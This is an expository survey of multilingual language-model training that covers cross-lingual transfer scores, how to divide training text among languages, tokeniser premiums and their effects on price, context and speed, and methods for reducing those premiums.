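To measure how much one language helps another, Longpre and colleagues defined a bilingual transfer score. They train a model with 2 billion parameters on the target language alone and record its loss after 42 billion tokens. They then train a second model of the same size on an equal mixture of the target language and a source language, and count how many tokens it needs in total to reach the same loss. The score is 2 minus the ratio of the second model's token count to the first model's.

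Portuguese can serve as the target and Spanish as the source. If Spanish neither helped nor hurt, the mixed model would need 84 billion tokens to match the Portuguese-only model, because half its tokens are Spanish and it would still need the full 42 billion of Portuguese. Its score would be 2 − 84/42 = 0. If it needed only 63 billion tokens, 31.5 billion of them Portuguese, the score would be 0.5. If it needed 105 billion, the score would be −0.5, which would mean the Spanish had hurt.

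The published matrix of scores is harder to interpret than this definition suggests. Longpre and colleagues describe the plotted scores as "normalized" but give no formula. In the description of the downloadable version, Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026), higher scores mean more synergy and lower scores mean more interference, with no mention of a zero point. A negative score may therefore mean that a language does harm, or only that it helps less than others do, so the order of the scores is a better guide than their sign.

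Most of the scores are also estimates. The team measured only 80 to 90 of the 1,444 directly, all between ten widely used languages such as English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. To estimate the rest, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, continued its training on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss changed in the others. A statistical model then converted those changes into transfer scores. On measured pairs that were not used to fit it, it explained 85% of the variation.

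English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main matrix, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. In a summary of the study, also titled *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) say English, French and Spanish help many languages because of the quality, variety and quantity of their web text. Many of the other results match what a linguist would expect. For example, Swedish and German help Norwegian most, Indonesian helps Malay, and Hebrew helps Arabic.

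Two languages help each other more if they share a script or belong to the same family, and script had the larger effect. Pairs with the same script scored −0.23 on average, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages with the same alphabet share tokens, so what a model learns about a piece of a word in one language carries over to the other.

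Transfer often runs in one direction. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B had almost no relation to how much B helped A (correlation −0.11). Close relatives such as French and Spanish, or Russian and Ukrainian, helped each other about equally, but Chinese and Persian did not, and neither did Russian and Vietnamese.

Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language in the matrix. Both use a form of the Arabic script, and Urdu is very close to Hindi in speech, so sharing a script or a family was apparently not enough to help them. The team measured ten other languages directly and estimated the scores for Urdu and Pashto with a statistical model trained entirely on languages with much more text. It is therefore hard to know whether Urdu and Pashto really transfer badly or whether the estimate fails for languages like them. Noisy text could also explain the negative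 scores.

Other teams have measured transfer in different ways and found the same general pattern. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. It averages how much a language lowers the loss when added to every possible combination of the other languages. An exact calculation for ten languages would require training 1,023 models, so the team used an approximation that needs only one. In one test they trained two models on text that was half Chinese. The other half was almost all Spanish with a trace of Japanese for the first model, and almost all Japanese with a trace of Spanish for the second. The second model predicted Chinese much better, although Japanese and Chinese belong to different families. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the large overlap in the two languages'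 vocabulary. The result contradicts the assumption in He and colleagues' law that languages help only members of their own family.

Foroutan and colleagues compared English and Russian as the main language in models that also learned a group of mostly Slavic languages. The two worked about equally well when the main language took up no more than half the training text. When it took up 60% or more, leaving little text for the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. This suggests that a close relative matters most when a language has very little text of its own. A mixture of English and Russian was better than either alone.

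The quality of the helping language's text matters too. For *ÜberWeb* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained models with 3 billion parameters on text that was half English and half one other language. Replacing ordinary English text with the company's own selection, without changing the other half, raised scores in 12 of 13 languages (all but Bengali) by an average of 3.9% relative to the starting score. Improving both halves raised scores by 16.9%, so a language gains most from better text of its own. Adding machine translations of English documents helped noticeably only when the originals were good. The company has an interest in finding that curation works, but the comparison held everything except the text fixed.

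### What each added language costs

If languages helped each other without limit, developers would add as many as possible. But a model has a fixed number of parameters, and languages compete for them. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with the same amount of text from each, and fitting

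L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of languages, D is the amount of text in the target language, and L∞ corresponds to E in the main law. The exponent φ came out at 0.11, so each added language slightly raises the loss by using up the model's capacity. But ψ came out at −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as the number of languages grows.

The fit gives the most compute-efficient way to add languages without raising the loss in any of them. Doubling the number of languages takes 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total, which is 17% less text per language. Quadrupling it takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text, or 32% less per language.

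Doubling the number of languages therefore takes about 1.96 times the computing (1.18 × 1.66), almost as much as training a second model for the new languages. The benefit is that each language needs less text, which small languages lack. This saving may be harder to get in practice, because the experiments took equal amounts of text from every language and the formula ignores repetition. A language with a few hundred million tokens cannot supply 83% of what English supplies, even if the model reads its text many times. The experiments also mixed at most 50 languages, so the rule is untested for models that cover hundreds.

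Foroutan and colleagues found almost no curse when they raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and English benchmark scores went from 50.1% to 49.6%, well within the margin of error. When the smaller languages got a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. Longpre and colleagues probably got different results because they divided the text differently. In natural proportions, the 400th language adds so little text that it hardly competes with the others, but the model also learns very little of it. With equal shares, each language has enough text to compete for the model's capacity.

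The same team showed that the amount of text in a language matters more than its share of the total. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss in 29 languages other than English stayed about the same until English took up more than 40% of the text, and then rose. But when they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, the loss in those languages hardly changed, even with English at 60% of the total. Llama 3's small share of non-English text is therefore less of a handicap than it sounds, because it came to more than a trillion tokens. Nobody outside Meta knows how the company divided those tokens between languages.

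They also tried training on the languages in stages, starting with English alone or with four major languages and adding the rest later. Each time they added new languages, loss in the earlier ones jumped. By the end of training, the smaller languages had about the same loss regardless of the order.

Languages seem to interfere with each other less in larger models. Longpre and colleagues found that as models grew, pairs of languages that helped each other helped slightly more, and pairs that interfered with each other interfered much less. If the trend continues, each language would cause less interference in commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters than these experiments suggest, but the team had no models of that size to check.

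### Starting afresh or from a multilingual model

A developer who wants a good model in one language can train it from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model on that language. Longpre and colleagues call the second option fine-tuning, but they mean extra pretraining on ordinary text rather than post-training. They first trained multilingual models on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, with 5% of the text in English and at most 1.42% in any other language. They then continued training these models on one language and compared the result with a model of the same size trained on that language alone.

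The model that started from a multilingual model did better at first, but the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. For models with 2 billion parameters, the crossover came after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Larger models need more computing to reach that point. The researchers offer no firm explanation for why the advantage disappears, and a different multilingual model would move the crossover. These counts exclude the trillion tokens used to train the multilingual model, a step the developer can skip if someone else has already released that model.

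Most languages have less than 144 billion tokens of text, so starting from a multilingual model is better for them than training from scratch. Even Finnish has only about half that much in HPLT 3.0, and Basque has far less. Hindi has 7.9 billion tokens in MADLAD-400, so a model would have to be trained on all of them 18 times to reach 144 billion. Training from scratch is worth considering only for perhaps a few dozen languages with a great deal of text.

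### Dividing the text between languages

A developer of a multilingual model also has to decide how much of the training text to give each language. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, a study from ByteDance, propose a method for this called CLIMB. It starts from a measure they call the interaction-aware ratio. Suppose a model reads 100 billion tokens, 10% of them Arabic, and predicts Arabic as well as an Arabic-only model that had read 16 billion tokens. Arabic's actual share is 10% and its effective share is 16%, so the other languages have contributed the equivalent of 6 billion tokens of Arabic. (The 16 is invented for the example.)

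More than 300 experiments showed that text in other languages matters most when a language has a small share of the mixture, and that it matters less as the total amount of text grows. Longpre and colleagues also found that transfer scores fall with longer training. CLIMB's law adjusts the weight of each helping language to the total amount of text, while Longpre and colleagues' law keeps each weight constant. Theirs suits small languages better because it discounts repeated text, which CLIMB's does not.

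CLIMB first finds the balance of effective shares at which a little more text would reduce the loss equally in every language, after adjusting for how important the developer considers each one. It then searches for actual shares that come close to this balance while making the total effective text as large as possible. A language that gains a lot from its neighbours can get a larger share than it would if considered alone, because each token given to it brings more of the neighbours' text into use.

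Unlike Longpre and colleagues, the ByteDance team tested the results on benchmarks. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in 16 languages, changing only how they divided the text among the languages. Across all the tests, models using CLIMB's shares beat the others by about 1.85% on average, and by 3.4% with 7 billion parameters. On a knowledge exam in many languages, CLIMB scored 31.8%, against 30.2% for natural proportions and 29.1% for equal shares. The gains are small, and on a Chinese knowledge exam equal shares scored higher than CLIMB, 34.8% to 33.7%.

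The division of text among languages also mattered less than other choices. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, a slightly larger model trained on far more text, scored 34.3% on the multilingual exam and 45.2% on the Chinese one. The best shares change with scale. When there is little text in total, CLIMB gives a larger share to languages that a model learns quickly. With more text, it shifts towards languages where the loss keeps falling for longer, so a mixture that works for a small experiment may be wrong for a commercial model.

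Calculating the shares takes six training runs per language, or 96 for the 16 languages in the study. Each run used 64 high-end chips for about ten hours. All 16 languages, which include English, Chinese, Thai and Turkish, have plenty of text on the web. Guo and colleagues did not test the method on a language with less web text, such as Irish or Swahili, where help from other languages should matter most.

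## What does splitting text into tokens cost a language?

Scaling laws measure training text in tokens, and companies charge developers by the token to use a model, but a token holds much less text in some languages than in others. The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokeniser, uses a vocabulary that developers fix before they train the model. If the vocabulary has one token for an English word but none for the Hindi word with the same meaning, the tokeniser has to split the Hindi word into several tokens. Hindi speakers then pay more and wait longer for the same answer. It is harder to establish whether they also get a worse answer.

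### How a tokeniser gets its vocabulary

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the encoding used by nearly all web pages, takes one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Greek, Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for most Chinese characters and for characters in Thai and Devanagari, the script of Hindi. "Water" is therefore 5 bytes long. The Hindi word for water, पानी, has four characters (two consonants and two vowel signs) and is 12 bytes long.

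Most current tokenisers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a method that began in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, which starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. A program counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large sample of text, merges the most common pair into a new token throughout the sample, and counts again. The program stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. To split a new text, the tokeniser turns it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

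Suppose the sample contains "water" nine times and the Hindi word for it, पानी, once. Every pair of neighbouring letters in "water" occurs nine times. The most common pair in पानी, the two bytes that begin three of its four characters, occurs only three times. The first four merges therefore turn "water" into a single token (w+a, wa+t, wat+e, wate+r), while पानी is still 12 tokens. The fifth merge joins the two common bytes in पानी and reduces it to nine tokens. Making it a single token would take eight more merges. If the developers stopped after five, the word for water would take one token in English and nine in Hindi.

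Real vocabularies are far larger, but languages still compete for places in them according to how much of the sample they fill.

### Measuring the token premium

Researchers compare languages by counting tokens in translations of the same text:

token premium = tokens needed for a text in the language ÷ tokens needed for the same text in English

A premium of 2 means a text takes twice as many tokens as its English version. Token fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is another common measure, but it is a poor way to compare languages because words in some languages hold more meaning than words in others. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, give the example of a single Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus".

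The problem became widely known in 2023. Petrov and colleagues reported premiums of up to 15, and *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that some languages took about five times as many tokens as English with ChatGPT's tokeniser. Much has changed since then, and the table shows the premiums that *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) measured for three generations of OpenAI's tokenisers.

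| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Urdu | 6.33 | 4.43 | 1.68 |
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |

Shan, a language of Myanmar, has the highest premium in the study at about 19, but that figure is for a tokeniser from 2019. The largest improvement came in 2024 with GPT-4o, whose vocabulary of 200,000 tokens is twice the size of GPT-4's. OpenAI's GPT-5 models use the same tokeniser as GPT-4o.

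Some very low premiums in the same study are probably errors. Google's T5 model, from 2019, appears to need only 0.29 tokens of Chinese for each token of English. Churchill and Skiena suggest that its vocabulary included many Chinese characters, but they counted only ten three-byte characters in it, and nearly all Chinese characters take three bytes. Câmara (2026) explains in *Inherited Weights* that a tokeniser that does not cover a script may instead replace a long stretch of text with a single "unknown" token, which discards the text and lowers the count.

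GPT-4o's tokeniser helped some languages much less. Câmara, the founder of a Brazilian AI company, counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Amharic's premium fell only from 10.0 with GPT-4's tokeniser to 6.8 with GPT-4o's. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that the premium rose from 12.76 to 13.72 for Santali, a language of eastern India with its own script.

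The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of language. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokeniser, but 4.50 with Qwen2.5's and 4.44 with that of Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model from 2023. The test had only 120 items, all from beginners' lessons in Python programming, and the Bengali versions kept English error names, which lowers the premium. Arimbur and colleagues used 2,009 sentences of general text from the FLORES-200 collection and found larger premiums for Bengali but a similar pattern across models.

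| Language | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral-Nemo | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 4.43 | 2.81 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.04 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 6.11 | 3.07 | 2.18 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.26 | 4.48 | 2.94 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 9.73 | 5.58 | 12.93 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 8.93 | 6.44 | 12.45 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Newer versions of these models have not necessarily improved. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has the same vocabulary as V3. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that Qwen3 still needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, though it officially supports Odia. The Indian company Sarvam built its tokeniser for Indian languages.

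Languages written in the Latin script usually have lower premiums, but Yoruba is an exception. It had the highest premium of the five languages that Roy and colleagues tested with GPT-4o's tokeniser, at 2.37, although their Yoruba text was machine-translated. On the human-translated Declaration, Câmara found a premium of 3.14 for Yoruba and 1.42 for Swahili, which also uses Latin letters. Yoruba's premium is probably high because the language marks tones with accents and puts dots under some letters. The letter ẹ takes three bytes, as many as a Devanagari character, and probably few of the merges cover sequences that contain it.

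The way a file stores accents can also distort a measurement. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Câmara found a premium of 3.56 for Vietnamese, while Churchill and Skiena found 1.50. A computer can store an accented letter either as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate accent marks. Câmara's Vietnamese text probably uses separate marks, because Qwen2.5's tokeniser, which combines them before splitting the text, gave a premium of only 1.47 on it. Yoruba's premium stayed high with Qwen2.5 (4.24), so it is probably real.

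French also needs more tokens than English, despite its abundant text. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in the same news stories with seven tokenisers in current use and found that French needed 31% to 58% more than English. The tokeniser that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 share needed 45% more. Chinese ranged from 5% fewer tokens than English to 40% more, and needed fewer than French with six of the seven. The French translations were 18% longer than the English originals in characters, and the tokenisers also used 11% to 33% more tokens per character. Breton and Corsican needed about twice as many tokens as English, and Walloon and Tahitian around two and a half times as many or more. These regional figures are approximate because they come from a single short text, the Declaration.

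### Why equal treatment does not give equal premiums

The predominance of English in the sample text does not fully explain the premium. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on a single language, for 97 languages in all. Every language got the same 300 megabytes of text, but when the researchers compared tokenisers with the same vocabulary size, some languages still needed far more tokens than others for the same sentences. Raising the vocabulary from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens lowered the count for every language but did not significantly narrow the differences between them.

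Spaces cause part of the difference in token counts between languages. Most tokenisers cut text at spaces before merging, and no merge can cross a cut, so a language that uses more spaces to express the same content ends up with more tokens. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, both the average number of tokens and the differences between languages fell. Differences in word structure may also make some languages harder for models to learn in other ways. Some cutting rules treat vowel signs as punctuation, which splits South Asian text in the middle of a written character. Under such a rule, पानी can never become a single token.

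The sample still matters. Serval trained tokenisers with a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 tokens on mixtures of French and English. The French premium was about 1.82 with no French in the sample and 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the French share from 25% to 75% cut the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A modest share of the sample brings most of the benefit, but a commercial chatbot's tokeniser has to divide its vocabulary among dozens of languages and computer code, which makes it harder to give each language even a modest share.

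### Price, context and speed

If a company charges the same for every token, a text with a premium of 2 costs twice as much to process. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for a customer-support chatbot that handles 100,000 chats, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. At list prices from November 2026, converted from rupees at their exchange rate, GPT-5 mini would cost about $100 in English, $157 in Hindi and $501 in Odia. The estimate assumes that the chatbot replies in the user's language and that the premium for general text also applies to support chats. Any fixed instructions in English would cost the same whatever the user's language, which would shrink the relative difference. Real conversations also vary in length, so their cost need not follow the premium exactly.

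The choice of model can affect the price more than the choice of language. With Sarvam's 105B model, the same chatbot would cost about $38 a month in English and $54 in Odia. With GPT-5 mini, the Odia version would cost roughly nine times as much. These figures don't measure the quality of the models' answers.

The premium is also a bad way to compare prices between companies, because it compares each tokeniser's count for a language with that same tokeniser's count for English. In Serval's test, Claude's tokeniser needed 84,000 tokens for English news stories that the other tokenisers encoded in 52,000 to 54,000. A French speaker can find out which model is cheaper by counting the tokens in a French document with each tokeniser and multiplying by each company's price per token.

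Some pricing rules make the difference larger. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the input is up to 200,000 tokens long, and $4 when it is longer. Serval simulated a program that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each step and resends the whole history every time. French takes 1.41 times as many tokens as English in Google's tokeniser, so it passes 200,000 tokens at step 29, while English does so at step 41. Between those two points, each French step costs 2.8 times as much as the English one, and the total extra cost of French rises from 41% to 112% before falling again. The simulation leaves out discounts for text already processed, which would reduce the bill in both languages.

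The premium also reduces how much text a model can take into account at once. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at a time, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. At the premium of 1.56 that Roy and colleagues found for Bengali, a window of 128,000 tokens holds an amount of Bengali text that would take about 82,000 tokens in English. For Yoruba the figure is about 54,000.

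In 2023 this often affected results. ChatGPT's window was 4,096 tokens, and Ahia and colleagues tested it on tasks such as summarising news articles, with worked examples in the prompt. In Telugu and Amharic, most articles took up so many tokens that they left no room for even one example. In most of the languages where examples did fit, they improved the results. Windows are now much larger, so the limit matters mainly for long documents and conversations. Even Santali, which needs 13.72 times as many tokens as English, could fit the equivalent of about 9,300 English tokens into a window of 128,000, more than twice what ChatGPT could handle in English in 2023.

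A higher premium makes answers slower because a model repeats its calculations for every token it writes. At the same number of tokens per second, an answer in Hindi with a premium of 1.57 takes about 57% longer to write than the same answer in English. With a premium of 5, an answer that would take ten seconds in English takes fifty. People who run a model on their own phone or laptop don't pay for tokens, but they still wait longer.

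### Do more tokens cause worse answers?

Languages that need more tokens to say the same thing tend to get worse answers. This may be because breaking words into fragments makes a language harder for a model to learn and understand. Or scarce text may cause both problems, because few of the language's words and word parts become single tokens when developers build the vocabulary, and the model then has little to learn from.

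*The Token Tax* (2025) compared the accuracy of ten models in five subjects with the number of tokens per word in each language, including several African languages. Accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word for all 50 combinations of model and subject. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and 12 of those passed a stricter test. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. But according to the paper, languages with less training text also tend to have more tokens per word, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two.

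Fragmentation seems to do much less harm in languages with plenty of text. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how finely tokenisers split dates with how accurately models converted times between time zones. Finer splitting correlated with lower accuracy in Hausa (−0.74) and Arabic (−0.54), but hardly at all in English, German or Chinese (−0.15 to −0.01).

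One reason may be that models learn to put the pieces back together. Mehta and colleagues looked inside Qwen3 and other models as they processed split words. The name "Layla", for example, is split into "L", "ay" and "la". The model forms "Lay" in its first layer of calculations and the whole name by the fifth. The same happened in languages from English to Gujarati. The researchers built a method on this ability, but it worked badly for languages the models do not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. The models had probably seen too little text in these languages to learn to reassemble their words.

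Experiments that change only the tokeniser give the best evidence on cause. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut built or collected 54 tokenisers. They trained a model with 1.27 billion parameters for each one, using about 9.2 billion tokens from the same mixture of 31 languages. Changing the tokeniser changed the loss in every language by more than the chance variation between repeated runs. The effect tended to be larger in languages with less training text (a correlation of −0.52). Of the 25 single changes the researchers tried, building the tokeniser from English text alone did the most harm. Leaving a language out of the text used to build the tokeniser raised the loss in that language in all 31 cases, most of all in Chinese.

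A tokeniser can make a model worse at a language, but giving a small language more of the vocabulary did not make the model better at it. When Meister and colleagues gave all the languages except English equal shares of the tokeniser's sample, the 15 languages with the smallest shares ended up with a higher average loss in all five tokenisers they changed. They also tried giving the largest shares to the languages with the least training text. Tamil got the largest share of all and had the biggest rise in loss. The researchers suspect that the model saw too little Tamil to learn what all the new tokens meant, since it has to learn each one from the passages where it occurs. When they used more text so that the model never read the same document twice, the rise for Tamil was about half as large.

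The results also suggest that the premium can do harm indirectly. Tokenisers that packed a language into fewer tokens generally gave a lower loss in it. But every model read about the same number of tokens, so a model with a more compact tokeniser read more text. When the researchers adjusted for this, the advantage was significant under only one of their four methods. A developer who gives each language the same number of tokens therefore gives less text to a language with a high premium. This is easy to fix for Hindi, where more text exists, but harder for Santali.

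Meister and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte, the total loss on a text divided by its length in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure can make a model look better because of its tokeniser, even before training begins. Suppose two untrained models each have a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and give every token the same probability, which means a loss of 17 bits per token. If one tokeniser fits four bytes into a token and the other fits two, the first model scores 4.25 bits per byte and the second 8.5. The first looks twice as good, although neither has learned anything. This bias can't easily explain the result for Tamil, because more Tamil tokens in the vocabulary should mean more bytes per token and so a better score, but the score got worse.

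A larger problem is that small changes in loss may not matter to users. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 models that differed in their tokeniser. They found only weak correlations between loss, measured in bits per byte, and scores on English tests of grammar, mathematics and programming (from −0.30 to 0.02, where a strong negative correlation would mean that models with lower loss score better). Meister and colleagues' models were too small to do better than chance on some of their multilingual exams.

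Foroutan and colleagues tested whether a lower premium leads to better answers. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some with ordinary byte-pair encoding and some with a version modified to even out the premium. Across 12 kinds of test in 22 languages, the models with the modified version scored slightly higher in 14 languages and slightly lower in 6, almost always within the margin of error. But the test could have missed a real benefit, since the ordinary model scored 31.3% in Tamil, where guessing would give 31.25%, and both kinds of model scored just below chance in Bengali.

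The experiments suggest that scarce training text is the main cause of worse answers. The tokeniser makes them worse still when its vocabulary has few tokens suited to a language. Bengali's token premium is more than twice as high with Qwen2.5's tokeniser as with GPT-4o's, but that alone is not a good reason to expect Qwen2.5 to understand Bengali less well.

### Four ways to lower the premium

#### Larger multilingual vocabularies

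The most common remedy is a larger vocabulary, learned from text in more languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, which took this approach, Hindi's premium fell from 4.78 to 1.57 in Arimbur and colleagues' measurements, and Telugu's from 8.32 to 1.94. The change also removed the need to type Indian languages in Latin letters, an old workaround. With GPT-4's tokeniser, Latin letters needed only 25% to 53% as many tokens as the native script. With GPT-4o's, the two needed about the same number in most languages, and with Sarvam-30B's, Latin letters usually needed more.

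The size of a tokeniser's vocabulary matters less than how developers divide it among languages. Sarvam's first tokeniser has 68,096 tokens, about a third as many as GPT-4o's, but its premium for Hindi is only 1.14. This is partly because it covers other scripts poorly and is less efficient in English. Its premium for Urdu, which is written in Arabic script, is 7.41. Sarvam's later tokeniser has 262,144 tokens, and its premium is 2.50 or lower for all 25 Indian languages and scripts tested.

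A large vocabulary also means more computation, because a model must score every token in it each time it writes one. This hardly matters for a large model in a data centre, but on a phone the vocabulary takes up memory and slows down the writing of each token. Developers of small models therefore tend to keep the vocabulary small and accept that some languages need many more tokens for the same text.

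#### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

Foroutan and colleagues changed the rule for choosing merges. At each step, their program uses a small set of translated sentences to find the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content, then merges the most common pair in that language. In the example of "water" and पानी, the first five merges would go to Hindi, which starts with 12 tokens against 5 for English. Both words would then have 5 tokens.

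In this tiny example, the fairer method uses 50 tokens for the whole sample, while the ordinary method uses 18. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens shared among 30 languages, the difference almost disappears, because late merges in a large language save very few tokens. Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. The fairer method lowered it from 0.064 to 0.007, a drop of 89%, with no loss in overall efficiency. The method needs translated sentences for every language, but a small set is enough.

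The effect of token splitting on small languages needs more testing. Meister and colleagues' finding about Tamil suggests that extra tokens can do harm when a language has too little text for the model to learn them. Foroutan and colleagues found no such harm, but their models' scores in several languages were too close to chance to rule it out.

#### Adding tokens to a finished model

Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before pretraining, so changing it normally means training the model again from scratch. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, avoided this. The researchers took a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, and continued the merging process on multilingual text until the vocabulary reached about 128,000. Each token has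 an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model's calculations. Because each new token consists of old ones, the researchers could start its embedding as the average of their embeddings.

They then trained only the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens, and afterwards the whole model on another 400 billion. Swapping the tokeniser had lowered the model's score on a set of benchmarks by 5.8 points. The first stage recovered 4.8 of those points, and after the second the model matched or exceeded its original quality. When the second stage used mostly English text, answers to multiple-choice questions held up but the model got worse at writing. The new tokeniser needs 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi, 2.6 times fewer for Vietnamese and 4 times fewer for Thai. Allowing for the larger vocabulary, the team estimates that the model writes these languages 2.2 to 3.7 times faster. But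 the process took a trillion training tokens, which only a company with a lot of computing power can manage.

Mehta and colleagues tried a much less demanding method, FragMend. It finds fragments that a model already combines in its early layers, adds the combinations to the vocabulary, and works out their embeddings from the model's calculations. It needs as few as 1,000 passages of text, and only the embeddings need further training. In Burmese, it cut the number of tokens by up to a factor of three. For Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian, it saved more tokens than an earlier method based on whole words, with no further loss of accuracy. Choosing new tokens by how common they are, as byte-pair encoding does, sometimes cut performance by more than 60%. The researchers expanded the vocabulary for one language at a time, so they did not test whether dozens of languages could share the additions.

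Churchill and Skiena added tokens without any training, giving single tokens to characters that Llama 3.2 had split into several. The model's internal state at the end of a sentence was often similar before and after the change. They did not check whether its answers were as good.

Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokeniser, but the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. The way developers choose new tokens also matters. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compared two methods in 70 languages. Continuing the original merging process, as Smith and colleagues did, packed up to 9.6% more text into each token on average than adding tokens from a separately trained tokeniser, with almost no effect on English.

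#### Reading bytes directly

A model can also read bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary. *Back to Bytes* (2025) argues that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because every language then uses the same 256 tokens and no rare word or script falls outside the vocabulary.

Processing text byte by byte does not remove the premium, because languages need different numbers of bytes for the same content. Arnett and colleagues cite byte premiums of 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 3.94 for Shan. Shan would still do better than with GPT-4o's tokeniser, which gives it a premium of 8.10. French would also improve on its premium of 1.36 with that tokeniser, because the French text in Serval's test was only about a fifth longer than the English and most French letters take one byte. Hindi would probably do worse than its current 1.57, since पानी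 has 2.4 times as many bytes as "water". English would need several times as many tokens as now, because a typical English token holds several bytes and a model would have to process each one separately.

The extra length makes these models slow and expensive to train. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes them as consistently struggling to match ordinary models in training efficiency and performance. Some newer designs group bytes into longer units inside the model, for example by starting a new unit wherever the next byte is hard to predict. Others, such as those in *Byte Language Models* (2026), keep every byte separate and reduce computation by using only part of the model for each one. Foroutan and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether designs that group bytes treat languages equally. A model that predicts Shan poorly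 would presumably start new units more often in Shan, so Shan text would again need more units than the same text in a language the model predicts well.

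## Are some languages harder to learn even from the same amount of text?

Hindi needs more tokens than English for the same content, and it also has less text to train on. Even if a developer fixed both problems and trained identical models on equal amounts of English and Hindi, the Hindi model might still be worse if Hindi's grammar or writing system made it harder to learn. The evidence suggests that neither makes much difference when the two texts hold the same content. But nobody has shown this cleanly, partly because it is hard to define equal amounts of text in two languages.

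### What counts as the same amount

The Hindi word पानी is shorter than "water" in characters but 2.4 times as long in bytes, and its length in tokens depends on the tokeniser. Counting words doesn't give a fair comparison either, because some languages express more in a single word.

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, proposed counting bytes and then correcting for the language. They took texts with the same content in many languages and calculated

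byte premium = bytes needed for a text in the language ÷ bytes needed for the same text in English

Georgian has an estimated premium of 4.34, meaning that 4.34 gigabytes of Georgian hold about as much content as 1 gigabyte of English. A model that has read 1 gigabyte of Georgian has therefore read the equivalent of about 230 megabytes of English. Most of the premium comes from the script, because each Georgian letter takes three bytes. The rest comes from the number of characters needed to express the same thing.

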